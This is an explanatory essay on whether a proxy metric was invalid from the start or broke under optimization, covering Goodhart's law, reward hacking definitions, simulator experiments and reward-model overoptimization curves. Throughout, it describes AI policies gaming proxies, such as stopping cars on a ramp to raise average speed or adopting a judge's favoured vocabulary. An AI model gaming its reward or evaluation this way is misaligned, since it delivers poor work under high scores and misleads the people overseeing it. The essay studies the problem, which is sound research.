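# How to tell whether a proxy was invalid from the start or broke under optimization

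## Invalid proxies, proxies that break under optimization, and ordinary shift

In machine learning, a proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a target that is harder to measure. The target is what the designer wants, such as a correct answer or a shorter commute. AI developers use proxies to train and evaluate models. A score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) stands in for ability, and a rater's approval stands in for helpfulness. The output of a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as dishonesty from a model's internal activations, stands in for whether the model is lying.

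When a proxy rises and its target does not, either the proxy never tracked the target well, or it did until somebody started optimizing for it. An invalid proxy needs to be replaced, but a developer whose proxy broke under optimization may be able to keep it and optimize for it less strongly, or check it again on the outputs that optimization produced. The two cases look much the same in the end, since both give poor work a high score.

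The idea that optimization can break a good proxy is usually called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the version most people quote, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which is looser than Goodhart's. As the essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* points out, a vaccination programme can aim to reduce the number of smallpox cases without making that number a bad measure of smallpox cases. Goodhart's wording concerned indirect measures, which work only because they happen to correlate with the thing of interest.

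### How developers check a proxy and push on it

Initial validity is how well a proxy tracks the target on outputs that nobody has optimized for the proxy. To measure it, a developer compares proxy scores with gold labels on audit data, a fixed collection of outputs. A gold label is a judgement that the developer trusts as the target for the test and keeps out of the optimization. The result may be a correlation or, for a yes-or-no target, often an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the proxy gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Initial validity is narrower than what psychologists call construct validity, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains as how well a measure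 supports inferences about an underlying attribute. A correlation on one set of outputs is only one piece of evidence about construct validity.

The best-known learned proxy is the reward model. People pick the output they prefer from each of many pairs, and the developer trains a model on those choices to score new outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training algorithm then adjusts a language model so that its outputs earn higher scores from the reward model. The language model being optimized is called the policy, and the reference policy is its state before optimization began. Best-of-n is a simpler method that does not change the model. It draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

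Both methods change the distribution of outputs, and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures by how much. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the optimized policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over outputs from the optimized policy. It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as the optimized policy favours outputs the reference policy would rarely produce. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, so best-of-100 gives a divergence of at most about 3.6. KL divergence does not measure whether the change is harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, note that a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the target, while a small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially.

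Optimization pressure is anything that favours high proxy scores, and it does not require a training run. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, sorts the methods of applying it by what they change: the model's weights, the choice among sampled outputs, or the text of a persistent prompt. In one production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised a judge model's approval rate for the system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. It did so by adopting vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

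Choosing between models or training recipes also applies optimization pressure. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes an automated loop that improved the training of a 30-billion-parameter model by promoting whichever recipe raised an internal metric. In later rounds the metric reached record highs while the external score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. Pressure can also be unintentional. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, raises the test score whether or not anyone intended it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists contamination, selective reporting and tuning toward raters' preferences as ways a benchmark becomes the target of optimization.

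### Three causes of failure

A proxy can track its target poorly even before anyone optimizes for it. *proxymate* (2026), which describes a proxy-validation tool used at Meta, reports that in several applications the tool's main contribution was to reject candidate proxies that would otherwise have informed decisions.

Ordinary shift is a change in the data that selection for the proxy did not cause. Suppose a reward model learned from professional programmers' questions, and then beginners start using the product. The reward model may misjudge the answers beginners need even though the policy has not changed. *PROXIMA* (2026), a framework for scoring proxy metrics in online experiments, recommends continued monitoring because reliability can degrade as users and products change. A developer can look for ordinary shift by freezing the policy. If proxy and gold labels still diverge, optimization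 did not cause the divergence.

The remaining cause is selection for the proxy, where outputs change because high-scoring ones are favored. Selection can lead a policy to produce kinds of outputs on which nobody has checked the proxy. It can also concentrate the policy on errors that were already present among ordinary outputs, and Wahi is right that this doesn't require the policy to move far from them. In practice, several causes can affect the same proxy. A mediocre proxy may get a little worse as the users change, then much worse during training.

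### When a falling target counts as reward hacking

A definition of reward hacking has to require more than that optimizing the proxy makes the target worse. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows why, using "true reward" to mean the target expressed as a number to maximize. Optimizing the negative of the true reward lowers the true reward, but this is arguably not reward hacking, because the negated function was never a reasonable proxy. A definition therefore has to exclude such functions before it considers what optimization did to them. It also needs a threshold, because a merely mediocre policy is not obviously a hacked one.

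Laidlaw and colleagues anchor both requirements to a base policy, meaning the reference policy or some other plausible source of ordinary behaviour, such as a model of how people drive. A function is a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy obtains less true reward than the base policy does:

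J(optimized policy, true reward) < J(base policy, true reward)

J is the average reward a policy collects, with later rewards discounted. The negated reward has r = −1, so it is excluded before the inequality applies. Average traffic speed, as a proxy for short commutes, has a positive r under ordinary human driving, but optimizing it leads automated cars to block the on-ramps.

Wahi gives a toy calculation that shows why the anchoring matters. There are five possible outputs, each with a fixed probability and a known true reward, and the average true reward under the reference policy is 0.3085. One proxy overrates two poor outputs that together make up 4% of what the policy produces. Wahi's figures imply a correlation of 0.93 between that proxy and the true reward. Best-of-n raises the true reward to about 0.68, then lowers it toward 0.10 as n grows and the worst of the rare outputs comes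 to dominate the selections. Another proxy overrates the most common output, which is worthless and makes up half of what the policy produces. The figures imply a correlation of −0.43 for this proxy, and true reward declines as soon as selection starts. Someone who looked only at the heavily optimized outputs would find a high proxy score and a low true reward in both cases, but by Laidlaw's definitions only the first proxy is hackable, because the second never qualified as a proxy.

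The definitions require only that r be above zero, so a proxy with a correlation of 0.02 counts as hacked if optimizing it makes the policy worse, although most people would just call it a bad proxy. They settle the extreme cases but leave initial validity a matter of degree. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still builds directly on these definitions.

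An earlier definition, from Skalse, Howe and colleagues' *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), is much stricter, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also observes. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy's expected value can never lower the expected true reward. In their example, a robot cleans a house where the attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because choosing rooms that score higher on it never lowers the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two are worth more.

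If the robot may also randomize, the relevant set is all stochastic policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over this set, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is constant or the two rank every policy identically. The strict definition therefore classifies nearly every usable proxy as hackable. It cannot distinguish an invalid proxy from one that breaks under optimization, because it compares all possible policies regardless of which ones anyone is likely to reach. They acknowledge that their definition is conservative and suggest studying when hackable proxies are safe under limited optimization.

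### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the mechanisms into four types. *New paper* (2018), a short announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates each type with a basketball example.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy equals the target plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for high noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is 6′3″. Regressional Goodhart belongs under weak tracking from the start, because the noise was there before anyone selected on the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the most fundamental of the effects and unavoidable. The post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that it is not Goodhart's law, because the measure was decent but imperfect beforehand and gets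 no worse at the top of the range. For diagnosis, the objection seems correct.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. The relationship may fail there because someone fitted too simple a model to a limited range of observations, or because a different process governs the extremes. This is the central case of a proxy that breaks under selection. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the regressional form the easiest to beat, since Bayesian reasoning can correct for known noise. Extremal Goodhart differs from ordinary shift only in what moved the outputs. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low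 beyond their design tolerance. Such a failure is extremal Goodhart if the gauge met those winds because someone was looking for the highest readings, and ordinary shift if a storm brought them.

In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the target. For example, a person who wants to be taller notices that tall people play basketball well, and takes up basketball. Gao and colleagues suggest a version for language models. Long answers may tend to be good only because informative answers are long, in which case padding an answer makes it longer but not better. Audit data would show a real correlation between length and quality, and the failure appears only once something acts on length, so it too falls under selection for the proxy. However, Gao and colleagues expect its graph to look much like that of the regressional form, where the target fails to keep up with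 the proxy but does not turn downward, so the shape of a curve will not always identify the cause.

Adversarial Goodhart adds another agent with its own goals, such as the aspiring player who lies about his height. This is also selection for the proxy, but someone other than the designer is optimizing it. None of the four types covers ordinary shift, because Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse that optimization causes.

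### A noisy proxy and a reversing one

Let proxy A equal the target X plus independent noise Z, with both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues give the expected target at any proxy score, and the part that matters is the slope. For each unit of proxy gain, the expected target gain is

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise has nine times the variance of the target, the slope is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The correlation between proxy and target is the square root of that, about 0.32.

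Suppose the target has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Best-of-100 then raises the proxy by about 7.9 and the target by 0.79, whereas choosing on the target directly would have raised it by 2.5. Best-of-1,000 raises the proxy by about 10 and the target by about 1.0. These gains are small, but the target never falls, however strong the optimization. Among the top 1% of outputs by proxy score, the correlation drops from 0.32 to about 0.10 because the scores are so close together. The slope is still 0.1, so a developer who computed only the correlation would wrongly conclude that the proxy had broken.

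The guarantee against harm depends on the tails of the noise distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. With a bounded target and exponentially distributed noise, the target levels off as selection tightens. With power-law noise whose tail is heavier than the target's, proxy and target become negatively correlated among the top scores, so further selection does harm. By their rough rule, a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 would then be unsafe for selecting any group smaller than the top 49%. A high correlation on audit data is very weak evidence about the errors that a large search will find.

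Proxy B scores an answer by its length, in hundreds of words. The reference policy's answers are spread evenly between 100 and 300 words, and within that range the target equals the proxy. Past 300 words, the target loses a point for every additional hundred. On audit data, B's correlation with the target is 1. At 300 words, the proxy and target are both 3. At 400, the proxy is 4 and the target is 2, which is the reference policy's average. At 500, they are 5 and 1. Overoptimization, the regime in which the proxy score keeps rising while the target falls, begins at 300 words. Reward hacking in Laidlaw's sense begins only after 400, when the answers become worse than the reference policy's average. The example is artificial, but Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

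Whether B breaks also depends on the optimization method. Best-of-n can only choose among the reference policy's outputs, so if that policy never exceeds 300 words, B is safe at any n. Reinforcement learning can produce outputs that the reference policy never would. Suppose instead that one in 10,000 of the reference policy's answers runs to 500 words. An audit of 500 outputs has a 95% chance of containing no such answer. Best-of-10,000 has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and will select one if it does.

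An overoptimization curve, which plots proxy and gold scores against the amount of optimization, would distinguish A from B. Under A, the gold score rises at a tenth of the proxy's rate. Under B, the two scores rise along the same line until the gold score starts to fall while the proxy score keeps rising. Experiments with reward models have produced this rise and fall in the gold score, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that it can arise from selection alone. A developer choosing on audit data would always pick B over A, and that would be the right choice as long as nobody optimizes past 300 words.

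### Was the broken proxy ever right?

A natural objection is that proxy B did not break, because the rule that longer answers are better was false of 500-word answers before any policy had written one. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, contrasts overoptimization with overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, while an overoptimized model does get better at the proxy, but Lambert writes that the metric "was never quite right". The essay on smallpox cases similarly proposes that "teaching to the test" should be called "not testing the right thing".

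That is true, but validity is always relative to a set of outputs. The rule held for every answer the reference policy gave, and those were the answers the developer had reason to care about at the time. If a valid proxy had to be correct about every output a policy could produce, the theorem of Skalse and colleagues suggests that almost nothing short of the target itself would pass. Both A and B would then be "invalid", and the label would not help anyone decide what to fix. The relative claim, that B is valid up to 300 words and invalid beyond, can be tested.

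Lambert is right that the error is in the proxy, not the optimizer. A developer who can guess which outputs the optimizer will favor can therefore test the proxy on them first, in this case by commissioning a few 500-word answers and having people grade them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise concludes that developers need to validate proxies under the pressures those proxies will face, because a positive correlation in one distribution does not establish that maximizing the proxy maximizes the target.

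Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, put it as a slogan, "measurement validity does not imply optimization validity". Their experiment is a good illustration of how hard the slogan is to demonstrate. They built a metric of how well an AI tutor adapts a five-activity lesson plan to the learner, and fine-tuned a model to raise it on the 30 cases where the original tutor scored worst. The metric rose from +0.05 to +0.42, and the average rating from trained educators fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. The mechanism is clear enough. The metric scores each activity separately and takes the mean, so the best possible plan repeats the single best option five times, and the fine-tuned model did exactly that in every case. (It also attached stock descriptions to the activities, which may account for part of the drop.)

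But the metric had shown no relation to the educators' ratings before fine-tuning either. The correlation was −0.15 and statistically insignificant, and the educators rated the tutor's lowest- and highest-scoring plans about equally. So the study shows that optimization made the lesson plans worse, but not that it broke a valid metric. It doesn't quite show that the metric was invalid from the start either. At baseline, 90% of the ratings were a 4 or a 5 and the raters did not agree beyond chance, so the ratings could hardly have revealed a relationship even if there was one.

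## Traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators

A simulator avoids the noisy ratings that made the tutoring experiment inconclusive. Its designers define the true reward with a formula, so they can compute it for any policy and compare it with the proxy before and after training. They can also rule out ordinary shift, since the simulated cars and patients follow the same rules throughout.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated environments and trained agents of different sizes on them. Laidlaw and colleagues later tested their definition of reward hacking in three of these environments (traffic, an epidemic and insulin dosing) and in a small gridworld about watering tomatoes.

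### The traffic merge

In the traffic simulator, cars on an on-ramp merge onto a highway. Most cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving in which drivers go as fast as they can but brake when they get too close to the car ahead. A trained policy controls the acceleration of a few others. The target is a short average commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars.

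Average speed is a reasonable proxy under human-like driving. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a base policy to imitate the driver model, and found that speed and the true reward were positively correlated over the states and actions it visited. They then trained a policy to maximize speed without constraints. That policy stops its car on the ramp and leaves it there, so the highway cars no longer slow down to let cars merge. Because the highway cars greatly outnumber those on the ramp, the average speed goes up. The cars stuck on the ramp never arrive, so the average commute gets longer for as long as the simulation runs.

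Weaker optimizers did better with the same proxy. Pan and colleagues found that small neural networks learned to merge the car onto the highway, which slowed traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car instead, and the true reward dropped abruptly. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behavior a phase transition.

The true reward fell for five of the nine flawed proxies but not for the other four. One of those four, in the Atari game Riverraid, rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but survived much longer, and they scored more because the game also awards points for passing checkpoints.

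### The other environments and the results

In the epidemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown restrictions. The proxy includes infections and the severity of the restrictions but omits the political damage they cause. Pan and colleagues found that a larger network tightened restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. A government might struggle to defend such a policy because it imposes strict restrictions while the public sees few signs of infection.

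In the insulin simulator, the policy doses a patient with type 1 diabetes. Laidlaw and colleagues use low health risk as the target and a proxy that prioritizes the cost of insulin. Pan and colleagues had discussed the reverse case, in which the patient wants the cheapest treatment but the policy is trained to reduce risk. The correlation between two quantities is the same whichever one is the target, so we can't tell from it which one somebody actually wants.

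In the tomato gridworld, a robot earns true reward for the tomatoes it waters. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where they all appear to be watered.

For each environment, Laidlaw and colleagues compared a base policy with policies trained on the proxy alone, on the proxy with regularization, and on the true reward. The regularization subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy departs from the base policy. They trained each version with five random seeds. The table gives the median true reward, in thousands for traffic and insulin. Higher is better.

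| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone made every policy worse than its base policy, so all four cases meet Laidlaw's definition of reward hacking. The penalty column is better evidence about the cause, because it shows that the same proxies improved the target in every environment under weaker optimization. In traffic, penalized training closed about 84% of the gap between the base policy and the policy trained on the true reward. That would be hard to explain if speed carried no information about commutes.

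The epidemic case is less clear because penalized training closed only about a fifth of the gap. The proxy ignores political cost, so it may have been missing too much from the start. Alternatively, the best policies may be very unlike the base policy, in which case the penalty may have kept training away from them. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

The penalty column also somewhat overstates how well the penalties work, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's strength using the true reward. In traffic, a quarter of the best strength gave −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty at all. At half the best strength, the median was still good but the results varied enormously between seeds.

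### A lower bound on the true gain

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much the true reward must improve, given the initial correlation and how far the policy has moved:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is the optimized policy's average reward minus the base policy's, divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. As before, r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy.

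The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the optimized policy's behavior differs from the base policy's. For each combination of state and action, the optimized policy's frequency is divided by the base policy's. χ² is the average of this ratio over the optimized policy's behavior, minus one. It is zero when the policies are identical. If the optimized policy keeps only half of the base policy's behavior and does each part of it twice as often, χ² is 1. If it keeps only a fifth and does each part five times as often, χ² is 4.

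The factor √(1 − r²) is the standard deviation of the part of the proxy that the target does not explain. Multiplying it by the square root of the divergence gives the largest proxy gain that could have come from that part alone, so any gain beyond that must reflect the target.

Suppose the proxy gain is 1. With r = 0.8 and a divergence of 1, the square root is 0.6, and the guaranteed true gain is (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. With r = 0.3 and the same divergence, the guaranteed gain falls to about 0.15. With r = 0.8 and a divergence of 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so improvement is not guaranteed.

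A proxy gain of 1 requires a divergence of at least 1, so the first two calculations describe the gentlest optimization that could have produced it. For such cases the bound is too pessimistic. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives a tighter one:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

This gives 0.8, 0.3 and −0.24 for the same three cases. Both bounds reach zero when the divergence equals the squared proxy gain divided by 1 − r². For a proxy gain of 1, that divergence is about 2.8 if r is 0.8 and about 1.1 if r is 0.3.

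These thresholds express both faults in one formula. A low r means the proxy was poor from the start, and even the mildest optimization nearly exhausts the guarantee. A high r leaves room to optimize, but the proxy may still break once the divergence is large enough to use up that room.

A negative bound means the proxy may break, but it is not evidence of harm, because the policy might have moved somewhere the proxy still works. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r between 0 and 1 there is an environment where some policy improves on the base policy in both proxy and true reward, yet the bound never rises above zero.

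### Measuring the correlation before and after

The same quantities can be used to test for distribution shift caused by optimization. The test compares the correlation between proxy and true reward on the base policy's behavior with the correlation on the optimized policy's behavior. It also measures how much time the optimized policy spends in states that the base policy rarely reached. A low correlation on the base policy suggests that the proxy was invalid from the start. If the correlation starts high and collapses as the policy moves into those rarely reached states, optimization probably broke the proxy.

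In the traffic simulator, the proxy broke under optimization. Speed correlated with the true reward under human-like driving, but the correlation broke down under the optimized policy, which keeps a car stopped indefinitely on a ramp, a situation human drivers hardly ever create. Laidlaw and colleagues report the same breakdown in their other environments.

An earlier version of the test gave less clear results. Pan and colleagues computed the correlation from 30 simulated runs at two points, when training was less than 1% complete and when the proxy reward was highest. The correlation was lower at the later point but still high in most cases, even where the true reward had fallen. A correlation ignores averages, so it would not change if every run became worse by the same amount. The test therefore also has to compare the average true reward of the two policies. A fall in the correlation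 can mislead too, because selecting high scores narrows their range, which can lower the correlation, as the noisy proxy A showed.

The only negative correlation Pan and colleagues found was for the merge with speed in place of commute time. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for essentially the same proxy. Pan's group started from an almost untrained agent, while Laidlaw's started from an imitation of human driving. If the correlation was already negative for the untrained agent, the same proxy was invalid by one standard and valid by the other. I would trust the human-like standard more, since a designer who picks average speed presumably has ordinary traffic in mind, but the test is still only useful if the base policy is sensible.

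Checking for unfamiliar states is difficult, and comparing the actions that two policies would take is an unreliable shortcut. Pan and colleagues tried this comparison to flag bad policies without using the true reward. In a different traffic task, where lanes narrow at a bottleneck, the average difference in actions gave an AUROC of 0.89. For the speed proxy, it gave 0.53 or 0.55, depending on the measure of distance, barely better than guessing.

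In the insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step looks much like it if one compares only their actions, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. This is why Laidlaw's bound compares the states that policies reach as well as their actions.

Counting visits to every state is infeasible in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two policies' behavior apart and estimated the frequency ratios from its output. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reports that this classifier was badly undertrained. In traffic, its loss stayed near 1.4, the level expected from guessing, and longer training brought it below 0.2. Some policies penalized with the original classifier still visited states and actions that the base policy never reached, and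 training the classifier better greatly reduced this. In the epidemic and insulin simulators, the improved classifier found no such visits, but the paper warns that it may have missed rare events. Before concluding that a policy visits no unfamiliar states, a developer should therefore check that the classifier can detect them.

The bound also requires overlap, meaning that the optimized policy does only things the base policy does at least occasionally. If the optimized policy stops on the ramp and the base policy never does, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, however high r was. The base policy's data contain no information about what happens when a car stops there. The test can still detect that the optimized policy is doing something new, but only the true reward can show whether the new behavior is bad.

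Even a high r under a sensible base policy can mislead if a few states produce it. Suppose that 1% of driving time is spent in pile-ups, where speed and the true reward are both ten standard deviations below normal, and that the two are unrelated the rest of the time. The overall correlation is then 0.5, but a policy trained on that proxy can learn only to avoid pile-ups. Recomputing the correlation without the most extreme states would reveal the problem.

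All of this depends on knowing the true reward. Simulators are useful because they provide it, but in most applications it is unknown and r has to be assumed. The same paper on robust optimization says there is no principled way to choose r. Its settings, from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin, came from a search over several values, so they don't measure how good those proxies were.

### Why the best policies part

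The bound shows when optimization stops being safe, but not why an improving policy would start to get worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains this geometrically. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. Optimizing a proxy means moving as far as possible in the proxy's direction.

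If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, the first steps from the interior improve both. Eventually the path hits a face of the polytope and turns to follow it. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. With further optimization, the path hits more faces and turns again, and the true reward may start falling at any of these turns.

A simplified traffic example illustrates this. Let x be how fast the highway cars go and y how often the policy holds cars on the ramp, both between 0 and 1. Let the proxy be x + 0.5y and the target x − 0.5y. Starting from x = y = 0.5, following the steepest increase in the proxy raises x twice as fast as y. The target climbs from 0.25 to 0.625, at which point x reaches its limit. After that, the proxy can rise only if the policy holds more cars on the ramp, and the target falls to 0.5. The policy still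 ends better than it began, so this is overoptimization but not reward hacking in Laidlaw's sense.

The best policy for a proxy can also change suddenly as the proxy's direction changes. In the example, if the proxy gives y any negative weight, its best policy never blocks the ramp, which is also best for the target, but if the weight is positive, even 0.01, its best policy always blocks the ramp. The policy switches when the angle between proxy and target passes about 27 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues describe a similar jump at a critical angle in a small environment with two states and two actions. Such jumps may help explain the phase transitions in traffic. With a weight of 0.01, blocking the ramp barely raises the proxy, so a weak optimizer could easily miss that policy while a stronger one finds it.

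This angle measures proxy quality differently from r. The correlation gives most weight to what the base policy does often, while the angle ignores how often any policy visits a state. A proxy can therefore correlate strongly with the target under the base policy even when the angle between them is large.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true reward rises and then falls as a proxy is optimized, using grids, trees and random environments with randomly drawn pairs of rewards. This happened in 19.3% of their experiments, and less often when the angle between the two rewards was small. Since the rewards were random, that figure is weak evidence of how often proxies designed by people will fail. The geometry also gives a rule for stopping before the true reward can fall, but the rule needs an upper bound on the angle, so a developer must already know something about how good the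 proxy is.

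## Reward models judged by a gold reward model

Unlike the true reward in the simulators, the quality of a chatbot's answer has no known formula. People can judge answers, but plotting a single overoptimization curve takes a great many judgements, because the differences are small and must be measured at many points. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model, and let its scores define the target.

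The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. Gao's group sampled 100,000 pairs of answers from a policy and labelled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. They set the reference policy's average gold score to zero and measured gold scores in standard deviations. Since this setup has no disagreement between human raters, a proxy can go wrong only by learning the gold model imperfectly.

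One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single prompts fluctuate like this, but averages over many prompts are smooth.

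### The two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the reference policy. The average gold score R then follows one of two formulas, depending on the method:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, and the logarithm is natural. When β is positive, both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very light optimization. Gao's group kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra constant.

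They found both formulas by trial and error, so the best evidence for them is successful prediction of new data. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they later ran best-of-60,000.

For best-of-n, they took the divergence to be log n − (n − 1)/n, the upper bound given earlier. This is 0.64 for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, in nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 therefore adds only about four nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves the bound, and the exact value can be far lower. If a policy gives one of two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large n is, but the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000.

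### A shallow line and a steep curve

Two hypothetical proxies show how the constants affect the gold score under best-of-n. The shallow one has α = 0.2 and β = 0, so its gold score plots as a straight line. The steep one has α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| n | KL | d | Gold score, shallow proxy | Gold score, steep proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.49 | 1.25 |
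| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.63 | 1.16 |

The steep curve peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples, and overoptimization begins there. The two curves cross at d = 4, where both gold scores are 0.8. Somebody who tested only those final policies could not tell the proxies apart. But reducing optimization to d = 2.5 would raise the steep proxy's gold score to 1.25, while no lower d would raise the shallow proxy's score above 0.8. At d = 5, the steep proxy's policy is only as good as the reference policy, and beyond that it is worse.

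Best-of-n would need about 24 million samples to reach d = 4. A developer who uses only best-of-n might therefore never see the steep proxy do worse than the shallow one, and would be right to prefer the steep one.

### What alpha and beta measure

Gao's group interpret the two constants using Manheim and Garrabrant's types. The proxy's own score rises roughly linearly with d. If the proxy were perfect, the gold score would rise just as fast, so they use the amount by which α falls short of the proxy's slope as a measure of noise. The noise slope formula for proxy A describes the same effect, where the target gained a fixed fraction of what the proxy gained. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves the outputs away from the reward model's training data and its scores become less reliable.

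Under reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted reward models of every size, while β was steadily lower for larger models. On this reading, larger reward models are about as noisy as small ones but slower to break. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, give the α half of this reading a firmer basis. They consider a fixed set of items and optimize by giving each item a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score. For gentle optimization, they derive

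gain ≈ A√KL + B × KL

Since d is √KL, this has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, with A replacing α and −B replacing β. A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and target, times the target's standard deviation, so initial validity sets the initial slope. By this formula, the shallow proxy's slope of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14, and the steep proxy's slope of 1 to about 0.71. If proxy and target are jointly normal, as with proxy A, then B is zero and noise alone does not bend the curve.

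Choi and colleagues estimate A and B from repeated human ratings before any optimization. On one set of rated summaries, the actual gain at a KL of 0.10 averaged 0.215. Predictions from A alone missed by 0.031 on average, and adding B reduced the error to 0.017. But a KL of 0.10 is very little optimization (best-of-2 reaches about 0.19), and they warn that a negative B means the gain is flattening and doesn't predict a fall. Their method can therefore identify a shallow proxy in advance, but not the point where the gain from a steep one starts to fall.

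The β half is less secure. A bend in the curve rules out normally distributed noise as the only problem, but heavy-tailed errors could also cause the bend, and those may be present among ordinary outputs from the start. The α half is also incomplete, because the shortfall is measured against the proxy's slope, and Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

For reinforcement learning, α also depends on the units of KL. At d = 1 the logarithm is zero, so α is the gold score at a KL of one nat. Measuring KL in bits would give the same curve a different α, one that depends partly on the old β. The finding that α is the same for all reward models therefore depends on the choice of nats. I would take the split between noise and breakage seriously for best-of-n, where α is the initial slope, and treat it as a rough guide for reinforcement learning.

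### The same hump elsewhere

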